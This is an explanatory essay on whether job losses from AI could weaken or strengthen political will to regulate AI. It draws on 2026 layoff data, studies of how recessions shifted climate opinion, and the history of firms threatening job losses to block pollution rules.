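# Could economic disruption from AI weaken the political will to regulate AI?

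## What the question asks and where jobs and AI rules stand

Economic disruption from artificial intelligence mainly means the loss of paid work to software that does the same tasks more cheaply. Governments are deciding how tightly to regulate AI while this disruption is at an early stage, and there are two competing predictions about how it will affect regulation. One is that disruption will weaken regulation, because frightened voters will put work before everything else and AI companies can warn that a strict law would send jobs and investment elsewhere. The other is that disruption will strengthen regulation, because people who blame AI for their losses will demand action.

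Both predictions could come true together, since "regulating AI" covers at least two different things. AI safety regulation consists of rules meant to stop AI systems causing serious harm, such as required testing, incident reporting and limits on dangerous models. Job-protection rules for AI are meant to slow, tax, disclose or cushion the replacement of workers by AI. A copywriter who has lost her job to a chatbot has an obvious reason to want a tax on automation. She has no special reason to want a developer to test whether its newest model could help someone make a pathogen. Anger over jobs might carry both kinds of rule through a legislature, or it might fill the calendar with job protection and leave safety waiting. (A good deal of existing AI law, on election deepfakes or automated lending decisions for instance, belongs to neither kind.)

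### From a lost job to a law

The path from disruption to legislation has five steps, and it can break or turn round at any of them:

1. People lose work to AI, or come to fear that they will.
2. Voters change what they want from government, or how much they care about it.
3. Firms and workers find that they can threaten different things than before.
4. Officials change what they propose, support or block.
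5. A legislature passes a law, weakens it or drops it.

Gross job loss counts the jobs that disappear in the affected industry, and net job loss subtracts the jobs gained elsewhere. Economists usually care more about the net figure, but the political response may well depend more on the gross one, since a new job for an electrician in Louisiana is little comfort to a call-centre worker laid off in Phoenix.

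For voters, the most important distinction is between holding an opinion and voting on it. Salience is how much an issue counts when people vote or officials set priorities, as distinct from what people say they favour. Someone can tell a pollster that the government should test AI models and then choose a senator based on rents and wages. Crowding out happens when one problem loses attention because another has become more pressing, as when job worries displace concern about AI safety. Backlash is political action against a technology, industry or policy by people who believe it has harmed or threatens them. Ordinary polls are poor at telling these apart. A conjoint experiment does somewhat better. It is a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of each feature. For example, one proposal might combine mandatory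 testing with heavy job losses, and another might combine it with none. But respondents are still choosing on a screen, without having to weigh other issues as they would in an election.

Firms can make the jobs argument, the claim that officials should drop or weaken a proposed regulation because it would destroy employment. The claim may be true or false in a given case. Critics call it job blackmail when a firm threatens to close or move if the government regulates it, and uses the threat to turn workers and officials against the rule. Structural power is the influence a business has, even without threats or lobbying, because a government depends on its jobs, investment or taxes. A governor who shelves a bill for fear of losing a data centre is responding to structural power. This influence is hard to study because it doesn't appear in lobbying records. Workers can also apply pressure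 by threatening to strike, bargaining through a union or voting officials out, though striking, at least, requires them to still have jobs.

### How many jobs AI has cost so far

For job cuts attributed to AI, politicians and journalists most often quote the count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work and tallies the job cuts US employers announce. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

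The jump in share slightly overstates the change because total announced cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The 2025 total was unusually high because of DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, which accounted for 293,753 planned layoffs that year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). If the total had not fallen, AI's share would now be about 12%, still a large rise from under 5%. The number of cuts attributed to AI has grown 2.6-fold.

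The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI has not grown steadily. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In November they cited it for almost 21,000. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, whereas earlier it was mostly technology companies that did so.

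All of this relies on what employers say, which can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. Some employers probably blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labour at Georgia State University, calls it a "convenient boogey-man" for chief executives in Cameron (2026), *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. New York offers a rough check, because since 2025 the state has asked firms that file notice of a mass layoff whether AI played a part. In the first year, no notice cited it. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or companies may be more willing to mention AI to investors than on a state form with vague instructions. The count can also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that managers decide not to advertise and teams that shrink as people retire.

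Either way the figure is small beside ordinary turnover in the US labour market. Employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, so eleven months of AI-attributed cuts come to less than a tenth of one normal month's layoffs. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs concluded in November that the feared wave of AI layoffs had not come in 2026, because the layoff rate stayed historically low and new claims for unemployment benefit, at a four-week average of 195,000, were the lowest in the history of the series (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). The bank expects another year of few hires and few dismissals before displacement by AI starts to weigh more heavily. The November jobs report is weak evidence because it covers only one month, but it was worse than forecasters expected. Payrolls fell by 6,000 where they had predicted a gain of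 90,000, though unemployment also fell, to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Goldman's figures also show how hard it is to measure AI's net effect on jobs. Its economists count 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and they estimate that construction work connected with data centres has run 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because the layoff count omits jobs lost without a layoff attributed to AI, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. The bank's own model, which tries to capture the net effect in the industries AI affects, put the drag at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, Lichtenberg reports.

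### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

The best recent study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records instead of company announcements. The records come from the payroll company ADP and cover millions of US workers through June 2026. The study found no sign of widespread displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks instead of helping people do them.

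AI's contribution to the 19% gap is less certain. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Part of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The economists describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

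Other data support the same mechanism. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find a new job, not because they are losing jobs faster. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) saw no statewide surge in benefit claims from exposed occupations, though claims rose among exposed workers with college degrees and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

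Other evidence points the other way. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied new graduates in the summer of 2026, among whom harm from AI should be easiest to see. The graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young workers without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The findings may conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A graduate who cannot get a junior programming job and takes some other job lowers employment in programming without becoming unemployed. In a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their headcount over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase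 and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. That survey predates most of the year's layoffs attributed to AI.

The disruption up to December 2026 is real for some young workers but hard to find in the national totals. Its form matters for politics because when a firm never advertises a job, no one is dismissed, no plant closes, and the person who would have filled the job may never know that AI was the reason. In *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, Garekar (2026) similarly explains Washington's hesitation by pointing out that the losses are diffuse, unlike the factory closures that once hit the industrial Midwest.

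### The rules now in force

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and most of its AI safety regulation comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed their own laws aimed at the same companies, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The federal government has mostly tried to stop state regulation. In 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against such laws, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge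 state laws but cannot void them, and six months later states were regulating more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, but by late October Congress had not passed any such law. After the November midterm elections, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members but noted that the president might veto it. The European Union has had a general AI law since 2024. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, although in late 2025 the European Commission proposed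 delaying and simplifying parts of the Act in a package known as the AI Omnibus.

### Why fear may matter before the losses do

More people can fear losing their jobs than actually lose them. The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 amount to fewer than one in a thousand US employees, while 40% of respondents to an October survey by the retirement company TIAA considered AI at work a threat to their retirement plans, as Cameron reports. Workers who are afraid but still employed also keep whatever leverage their jobs give them.

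Politicians have already begun to propose laws based on forecasts of job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Senator Josh Hawley has cited the same range in support of a bill that would make companies report AI-related layoffs. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock in June 2026, when the layoff rate was near its historical low. Bills are easy to introduce, so these proposals don't show that fear of job losses can get a law passed, but they do show that it can put AI on a legislature's agenda before the losses appear in unemployment statistics.

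The jobs argument also depends on expectations, since a company can only threaten existing jobs or promise future ones. Both predictions could therefore start to come true now, before any wave of layoffs.

If AI does cause widespread job losses, their timing could make the two harder to separate. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs, who estimates that AI might displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, found that automation does little damage to employment in a healthy economy and much more in a slowdown, according to Lichtenberg. The share of workers employed as clerks, secretaries and machine operators fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, the largest job losses would come during a general downturn. Anger at AI companies might then peak just as voters worried about work of every kind and officials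 most needed to keep investors.

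## Whether hard times lower voters' support for regulation

The prediction that economic disruption will weaken AI regulation depends partly on voters caring less about regulation when jobs are scarce. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on environmental issues. The US recession that began at the end of 2007 more than doubled unemployment, and pollsters were already asking regularly about climate change before it began.

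A recession could lower voters' support for regulation in several ways. The simplest is described by Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. Under this hypothesis, people can only worry about so much at once, so a new worry about the rent pushes out an old one about the climate. People may also keep both worries but give the climate lower priority, because they need an income now and the benefits of climate policy may be decades away. Some may then adjust their beliefs to fit these priorities. A person who thinks global warming is dangerous but wants the government to put jobs first may feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, and one way to relieve it is to decide that warming is less dangerous. Kenny, in *The role of economic perceptions in influencing views on climate change*, discusses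 these mechanisms and adds that the media cover climate change less during a recession, which gives people fewer reminders of it.

Each mechanism should show up in different data. Lost attention should affect what people look up online or name as the biggest problem. A changed ranking should affect how they answer questions that force a choice between the environment and growth, and changed beliefs should affect whether they think the planet is warming at all. With AI, too, an accident might bring back voters who still favour testing AI models but have stopped thinking about it, but probably not those who have decided that the danger is imaginary.

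### Searches and surveys in the Great Recession

The Pew Research Center found that Americans' concern about climate change fell between April 2008 and October 2009. The share who saw solid evidence of warming dropped from 71% to 57%, and the share who called it a very serious problem dropped from 44% to 35%. In *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010), the economists Kahn and Kotchen examined whether unemployment was the reason, using Google searches, a national survey and a series of polls in California.

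For the searches they estimated an equation of this form:

searches = β × unemployment rate + state effect + month effect + error

The state effect gives each state its own baseline, so a state whose residents always search more about the climate does not distort the result. The month effect gives each month its own baseline, which removes anything that affected the whole country at once, such as Al Gore's Nobel Prize in 2007. The regression then compares changes between states, for example whether searches for "global warming" fell further in Michigan than in Texas if unemployment rose faster in Michigan. The coefficient β measures how much further searches fell for each extra percentage point of unemployment.

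Between January 2004 and February 2010, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered a state's Google searches for "global warming" by 0.052 standard deviations and raised its searches for "unemployment" by 0.060. A standard deviation here is the typical size of the ups and downs in a state's own searches. At that rate, a five-point rise in unemployment would lower climate searches by a modest quarter of a standard deviation. Kahn and Kotchen point out that one would expect two effects of similar size and opposite sign if one worry crowds out the other. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because many people who search for "unemployment" are presumably trying to claim a benefit, which need not displace concern about the climate.

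The fall in climate searches as unemployment rose was larger in states that leaned Democratic. The coefficients imply no fall in states where John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president in 2004, had won about 41% of the vote, and a slight rise in states where he had won less. Perhaps Republicans' concern was too low and steady to fall much. If so, crowding out mostly affects people who already cared.

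The national evidence comes from two surveys by the Yale Project on Climate Change, one of 2,189 adults in October 2008 and one of 1,001 different adults around New Year 2010. Each extra percentage point of state unemployment lowered the probability that a respondent thought global warming was happening by 3.4 percentage points. It also lowered support for regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant by 0.057 on a four-point scale, and agreement that Congress should do more by 0.104 on a five-point scale. Average unemployment in respondents' states rose by 3.6 percentage points between the surveys. By these estimates, that rise would reduce belief by 12 percentage points but support for regulation by only 0.2 on the four-point scale. The average respondent "somewhat" supported regulating carbon dioxide, and a drop of that size would not have moved the average into opposition.

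In California, the researchers matched county unemployment to eleven polls from 2008 and 2009, in which 22,983 people named the most important issue facing the state. Hardly anyone chose the environment even to begin with. When unemployment rose by 3.15 points from its average of 8.8%, the predicted share choosing it fell by half, from 1.4% to 0.7%, while the share choosing jobs rose from 9.8% to 13.2% and the share choosing the economy from 33.1% to 36.0%. Immigration, education and health lost ground too, which is what limited attention would predict, since nothing in that mechanism is specific to the environment. A second model, which gave each county its own baseline, showed the same pattern. Each extra point of unemployment took 0.4 percentage points from the environment and added 1.8 each to jobs and the economy. (The paper's text gives the last two as 17 and 18 percent, but its table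 shows 1.8 points.)

Both sets of survey results have a serious weakness. The main survey models have no equivalent of the month effect, so their estimates for unemployment include the effects of everything else that changed over the same months. The implied 12-point fall in belief nearly matches the entire national decline that Pew recorded, which is suspicious. When Kahn and Kotchen added a separate baseline for each survey wave, the effects of unemployment were no longer statistically significant. For the national survey, they attribute this to a lack of data, because unemployment rose in most states together, leaving little variation to work with. That may be right, but only the results from search data clearly hold up under the stricter test, and those measure attention. People in harder-hit states looked up global warming less, but this doesn't show that they wanted less regulation.

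### Unemployment or political leaders

The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal also blamed the recession in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012). According to Kenny, they found that higher unemployment went with weaker belief in global warming and less concern about it.

Badger observed in *Accepting Climate Change an Economic Luxury* that it makes sense for frightened workers to rank jobs above the climate, but it is odd for a recession to change their minds about whether the planet is warming. Scruggs and Benegal suggested that people had come to doubt the science because of cognitive dissonance. Those who had decided to put the economy first became more comfortable with that choice by doubting the problem.

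Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz challenged this account in 2017 with a survey of 1,043 people who answered in both 2008 and 2011. State and local unemployment, falling house prices and self-reported harm from the recession did not significantly lower respondents' concern about climate change, according to Aton (2020), in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*. Instead, support for climate policy tended to fall among people whose member of Congress was casting anti-environmental votes.

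Mildenberger's explanation is that voters take cues from politicians they trust, and Republican politicians changed their position on climate during these years. In 2008 the party's presidential nominee, John McCain, had his own climate policy. By the end of 2009 leading Republicans were citing "Climategate", a controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails, as proof of a hoax. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, came close to apologising for having filmed a climate advertisement with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

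The panel is better evidence about individuals than the earlier surveys, but it doesn't prove that voters changed their views because politicians did. Members of Congress may start voting against climate policy because they sense that their constituents' support has fallen. The recession may also have influenced what politicians told voters. When Congress considered a bill in 2009 to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, its opponents concentrated on energy prices, as Aton notes, and that argument presumably works better on people who are short of money. In that case, hard times did weaken support for regulation, but politicians had to link regulation to voters' finances.

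### Why the studies disagree

In repeated cross-sections, such as the two Yale surveys, different people answer the same questions each time. These surveys are good for detecting a change in opinion but poor for explaining it. A panel follows the same people over time, so each person's answers can be compared with their own earlier ones, and differences in fixed traits such as upbringing or schooling don't distort the comparison. A panel can still miss an effect that reaches everyone.

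Suppose that news of the recession lowers concern by ten points in every state, including states where few people lose their jobs. A comparison of 2008 with 2010 will show the drop, but not whether the recession, Republican leaders or something else caused it. A comparison of hard-hit states with sheltered ones will show no effect, because concern fell by ten points in both. A panel study will miss the drop for the same reason if it tests only whether concern changed more among people whose own finances or neighbourhoods suffered more. Panels also tend to be small, and random errors in both of a person's answers make the change between them harder to measure. A null result from 1,043 people therefore doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

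One way round this is to compare countries, since national moods differ between them. *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection* (Kenny, 2020) used World Values Survey data from 20 countries. The survey asked people to choose between protecting the environment, even if growth slowed and some jobs were lost, and promoting growth and jobs, even if the environment suffered to some extent. The paper compared answers from 2004–2007 with answers from 2010–2014 and allowed for any change common to all the countries. Support for putting the environment first had fallen where unemployment had risen. With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted probability of choosing the environment was 62% at 3.5% unemployment and 45% at 12.5%. In Spain, one of the worst-hit countries, the share choosing the environment dropped by 28 points, but the overall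 result holds when Spain is excluded.

Neither economic growth nor income per head had a significant effect once Kenny controlled for unemployment. AI could raise output while reducing employment, so if voters respond to the unemployment rate, a boom in GDP will not prevent crowding out. But twenty countries are a small sample, and the design cannot show whether unemployment affected voters directly or through what politicians and the media talked about.

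An experiment can at least remove the politicians. In December 2015 Kenny arranged for the polling company YouGov to ask 1,751 British adults about the economy and about climate change, with the order of the questions decided at random. Answering the economic question first could not change anyone's circumstances, but it put the economy at the front of their minds. It made no significant difference to whether they believed that humans were changing the climate. It did affect support for urgent action:

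| View of the economy | Support if asked about climate first | Support if asked about the economy first |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 39% | 47% |
| Neither good nor bad | 47% | 39% |
| Quite bad | 54% | 50% |

The sample was too small to test each row separately, but the difference between the first two was statistically significant. Kenny left out the 6% who rated the economy "very bad" because they were few and their answers were erratic. The effect is small compared with that of party loyalty. Predicted support for urgent action was 64% among Liberal Democrat voters and 36% among Conservatives. The experiment also can't show how long the effect lasts. Still, it is the clearest evidence that thinking about the economy can change how urgently people want action without changing what they believe.

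### People with jobs to lose

Averages across all adults may also hide an effect on workers. Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, followed a panel of Americans in the years after the recession. When local unemployment rose by one percentage point, people who were working or looking for work became three to five percentage points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. Retired people and students showed no meaningful change, according to the publisher's summary, *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021). Pooling workers with retired people would dilute the effect, which may partly explain why earlier results conflicted.

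Meyer's estimate implies that a five-point rise in unemployment would lower belief among workers by 15 to 25 points, enough to account for most or all of the national decline. That leaves little for Mildenberger and Leiserowitz's political cues to explain, so the two panels are hard to reconcile completely, even after allowing for retired people. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, which uses data from 2006 to 2014, supports Meyer on the main point. It reports that exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny climate change, although party and ideology were also strongly associated with belief.

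The 2020 pandemic offered a new test because it hit the economy suddenly and had nothing to do with environmental policy. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, compared answers from the same members of a large British panel in November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 (the economy should have full priority) to 10 (the environment should), the average person moved about 0.28 points towards the economy. The share who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. Both shifts are small, though statistically clear because the sample was large.

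The change was clearest among people who had kept their jobs. People who found work during the period also moved towards prioritising the economy, while those who were unemployed throughout moved towards prioritising the environment. Beiser-McGrath suggests that loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it, explains this pattern. If so, crowding out comes mainly from people who are afraid of losing what they have, which would make it relevant to AI already, because far more workers fear for their jobs than have lost them. But because the pandemic was also a medical emergency, a before-and-after comparison can't separate fear of losing income from fear of the virus.

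Evensen and colleagues appear to have reached the opposite conclusion for the same country. They surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when Britain was under fairly strict lockdown. Of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that humans were causing warming grew slightly stronger. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

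The two British studies are compatible because people still thought climate change was real and serious, even though they talked about it less and ranked it a little lower against the economy. Kahn later made a similar point, telling Aton that the recession doesn't turn people into climate deniers: "It's that they get distracted from long-term issues." American polls in 2022 showed the same pattern. Most voters still supported expanding clean energy, but fewer made global warming a priority as their attention shifted to the economy and the elections, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Environmental Polling Roundup August 5th 2022* (2022). The priority Europeans gave the environment also fell between 2019 and 2023, according to *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?*, but war and rising energy prices make the cause hard to isolate.

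Hard times therefore probably crowd out voters' interest in regulation, but by how much is uncertain. The evidence is better that they lower the attention and priority voters give an issue than that they change what voters believe about it. Polls that measure only which AI rules people favour could easily miss this effect.

Attention can also take a long time to return. Aton reports that in 2010 nearly half of Americans told Gallup that the news exaggerated global warming, 15 points more than in 2007. The figure did not fall back to its earlier level until 2016. A delay that long would matter more for AI, because the technology changes much faster than the climate.

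### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Kenny's estimates imply that if AI pushed US unemployment from its present 4% to 10%, the low end of Dario Amodei's range, the share of people who put the environment before growth and jobs would fall by about 11 points. There are two reasons to doubt that support for regulating AI would fall similarly.

One difference is that AI would itself be the suspected cause of AI unemployment. Climate policy did not cause the recession that began in 2007, and no one thought that a stricter limit on carbon dioxide would have saved the jobs lost in it. A worker who has lost a job to software, or expects to, may want the government to act against the companies that make it, much as the financial crash led governments to regulate banks more tightly. Beiser-McGrath treats the 2020 pandemic's lack of connection with the environment as a strength, because it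 isolates the effect of economic distress, but it also means that the downturn can't show what happens when people blame their distress on the thing to be regulated.

Voters may also see AI rules differently from environmental rules because of their expected effect on jobs. Many voters thought that protecting the environment would destroy jobs, and respondents to the World Values Survey question had to assume it would. A recession made those losses harder to accept. But a tax on automation or a limit on layoffs is meant to save jobs. Unemployment would make such rules more attractive, so the environmental evidence may even suggest the opposite of its real effect on support for them.

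AI safety regulation is closer to climate policy. Required testing guards against harms that many voters find remote and uncertain, and it doesn't help someone who needs work this month. Limited attention could therefore lower support for it even if no one thought it eliminated jobs. Blame could raise support, if voters who are angry with AI companies favor any rule that restrains them. Data on recessions that AI did not cause can't settle which effect would be stronger.

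## How firms use the threat of job losses against pollution rules

A recession can weaken regulation even if voters' views of it don't change, because officials become more afraid of losing an employer. Firms have long used that fear against pollution rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, dates the argument in Congress over regulation and jobs to the debate on the Air Quality Act of 1967. A decade later, Congress passed a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep evaluating how many jobs its clean-air rules might eliminate.

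### How job blackmail works

*Fear at Work* (1982), by Richard Kazis and Richard Grossman of the Washington group Environmentalists for Full Employment, is the fullest account of job blackmail. Workers who hear that a rule may close their plant can press their union, their mayor or their member of Congress to oppose it. The novelist Edward Abbey noted in his review of the book that firms have used the same threat against demands for safer working conditions (Abbey 1988, *Book Review*), which meant asking workers to give up their own protection.

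The company's threat can work even if it convinces only the steelworkers or only the mayor. A mayor who suspects a bluff may still give way if thousands of steelworkers believe the threat and vote accordingly. The steelworkers' views hardly matter if the mayor is frightened enough to give way without pressure from them.

Kazis and Grossman thought most of these threats were empty. *Beyond the Myths of Environmental Regulation*, Bello's (1983) sympathetic review of their book, reports that they cited an EPA study attributing 36,611 job losses over ten years to environmental rules, or fewer than 4,000 a year nationwide. Kazis and Grossman considered even this figure too high, because employers soon rehired many of the workers and had dismissed many others for unrelated reasons. They also cited a study that attributed 524,000 new jobs between 1970 and 1978 to pollution control.

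But counting closures is a poor way to find out whether firms were bluffing. When a threat succeeds, officials drop the rule and the plant stays open, so no one learns whether the company would have closed it. The EPA could only count closures under rules that took effect, and officials may have abandoned the rules most likely to shut plants.

The strength of a company's objection is also a poor guide to whether a rule endangers jobs. Kazis and Grossman argued that managers resist pollution rules, as they resist unions, because both reduce their control over the business. If so, a firm might threaten closure over a rule it could easily afford.

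### Gary, Indiana, and the unspoken threat

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson looked for cases in which a company got its way without threatening anyone. He compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted an air-pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary, which was also badly polluted, did not adopt one until 1962. East Chicago's industry was split among several companies, while U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had done little to fight regulation openly. People in Gary expected the company to object, and for years that expectation was enough to keep the issue off the agenda.

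It is hard to prove why something didn't happen, and two cities can differ in many ways. The residents of Gary might have decided that the jobs were worth the smoke. Steven Lukes, a theorist of power who drew heavily on Crenson's study, thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, but only if cleaner air would not put them out of work.

*Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974), a study of water pollution in Gary, gives more direct evidence of what the city's officials were thinking. Richard Hatcher promised a local water-pollution ordinance when he ran for mayor in 1967. At the time, U.S. Steel's Gary Works was the largest single polluter of Lake Michigan. It emptied more than 600 million gallons of water a day into the lake and the Grand Calumet River, along with about a ton of cyanide. Hatcher won, but the ordinance never came, partly because of a "tacit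 fear" in City Hall that pressure over water pollution might make the company leave.

In June 1971 the city's health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, got a search warrant and took river samples at the plant. The plant's superintendent called it a raid. State and federal authorities did not respond to the test results, and Hatcher did nothing to strengthen the commissioner's legal powers. Bornstein later resigned, partly because he felt City Hall had not supported him.

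The fear had some basis, since the cost of pollution controls often influenced decisions to phase out older steel mills. But Greer also gives other reasons for the city's inaction. Hatcher had no council majority in his first term, his aides gave water pollution a low priority, and few residents were demanding action. Gary drew its drinking water from three miles out in the lake, and the current carried the plant's waste towards Chicago. The city tried harder to reduce air pollution, which its own residents had to breathe, and had moderate success. The same company could have left over either air or water rules, so fear of losing it can't be the whole explanation. Gary's officials seem to have taken the risk only when their own voters would benefit. Environmental advocates told Williams (2026), in *Steel pollution still plagues Northwest Indiana*, that steel production still pollutes the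 area's air and water.

### Why officials depend on investors

Charles Lindblom offered a general explanation of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he wrote of the "privileged position of business". In a market economy, private firms decide how much to produce, where to build and how many people to hire. The public depends on these decisions and blames the government when they turn out badly. Officials can't order firms to invest, so they have to give firms reasons to. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* cites a recent example, Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

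The sociologist Fred Block explained the mechanism in more detail in an essay later reprinted in a collection (Block (1987), *Revising State Theory*). Officials of any party need a reasonable level of economic activity because it provides tax revenue and because voters turn against a government that presides over rising unemployment. Private investors largely determine that level, so they hold a veto over policy even if they never intend to use it politically. Each firm invests where it expects a profit, given its costs, its market and the general business climate. If a new policy makes enough firms cautious, investment falls and the government is in trouble, without any need for firms to conspire.

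Still, governments sometimes regulate business against its wishes. Block attributes the growth of regulation to pressure from workers and to officials' interest in extending their own powers. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because it is equally consistent with a rule passing or failing. It would be more useful to know when fear of losing investment outweighs the reasons to regulate.

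### A simple model of the official's choice

The following inequality is only an illustration, and no one has estimated its terms. An official drops a rule when

p × J × w > B

Here p is the official's estimate of the chance that the rule will close the plant, J is the number of jobs there, w is the political weight of one lost job, and B is the rule's political benefit to the official, measured in the same units.

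Suppose that a factory employs 4,000 people and the official believes there is a 5% chance that a new rule would close it. The expected loss is 200 jobs. If the rule is worth 300 units to the official, the decision depends on how much each lost job counts:

| | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of closure (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Jobs at stake (J) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Political weight of a job (w) | 1 | 2 |
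| Political cost of the rule (p × J × w) | 200 | 400 |
| Political benefit of the rule (B) | 300 | 300 |
| Decision | Keep the rule | Drop the rule |

The company makes the same threat in both columns, and the official finds it equally likely to be true. But losing a job is worse when other jobs are scarce, and a doubling is plausible. Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) used US Social Security records to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men lost an average of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. Political weight may not rise in proportion to lost earnings, but it probably rises with them.

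A recession may change the other terms too. A struggling firm can more plausibly threaten to close, which raises p, and B may fall if voters pay less attention to pollution. But a firm that has already cancelled its investments and laid off most of its staff has less left to threaten to cut. The effect of unemployment on the threat might therefore weaken, or even reverse, in a very deep slump.

The inequality also shows why a company can influence an official without saying anything, since p is only a belief and the official can form it unprompted. A dominant employer such as U.S. Steel in Gary has a large J, so even a small suspicion that it might leave can strongly affect the official's decision.

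### What the rules did to jobs

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) gives the best-known estimate of jobs lost to American air-pollution rules. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government decides each year whether each county meets the national standards for several pollutants. Factories that emit a pollutant face stricter rules if their county fails the standard for it. Greenstone used 1.75 million observations of factories to compare the growth of polluting factories in counties that failed with those in counties that passed. He also compared them with cleaner industries in the same counties, so that he would not mistake a local slump for an effect of the law.

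Between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in counties that failed federal air quality standards lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those in counties that met them, or 3.4% of manufacturing employment. This is far more than the EPA had counted, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 118,000 to 1,065,000.

Because the estimate is relative, it counts a job twice if the job moves from a strict county to a lenient one. If a company moves 100 jobs this way, the strict county loses 100 and the lenient one gains 100, so the gap between them grows by 200. If every lost job had moved this way, about 295,000 jobs would have moved and the country would have lost none. Greenstone doubts that all of them moved, because a lenient county could become strict later and a steelworks or paper mill is expensive to relocate. The estimate probably overstates the national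 loss from the stricter county rules, but the method cannot show by how much. The estimate also leaves out any jobs lost to the milder rules that applied everywhere.

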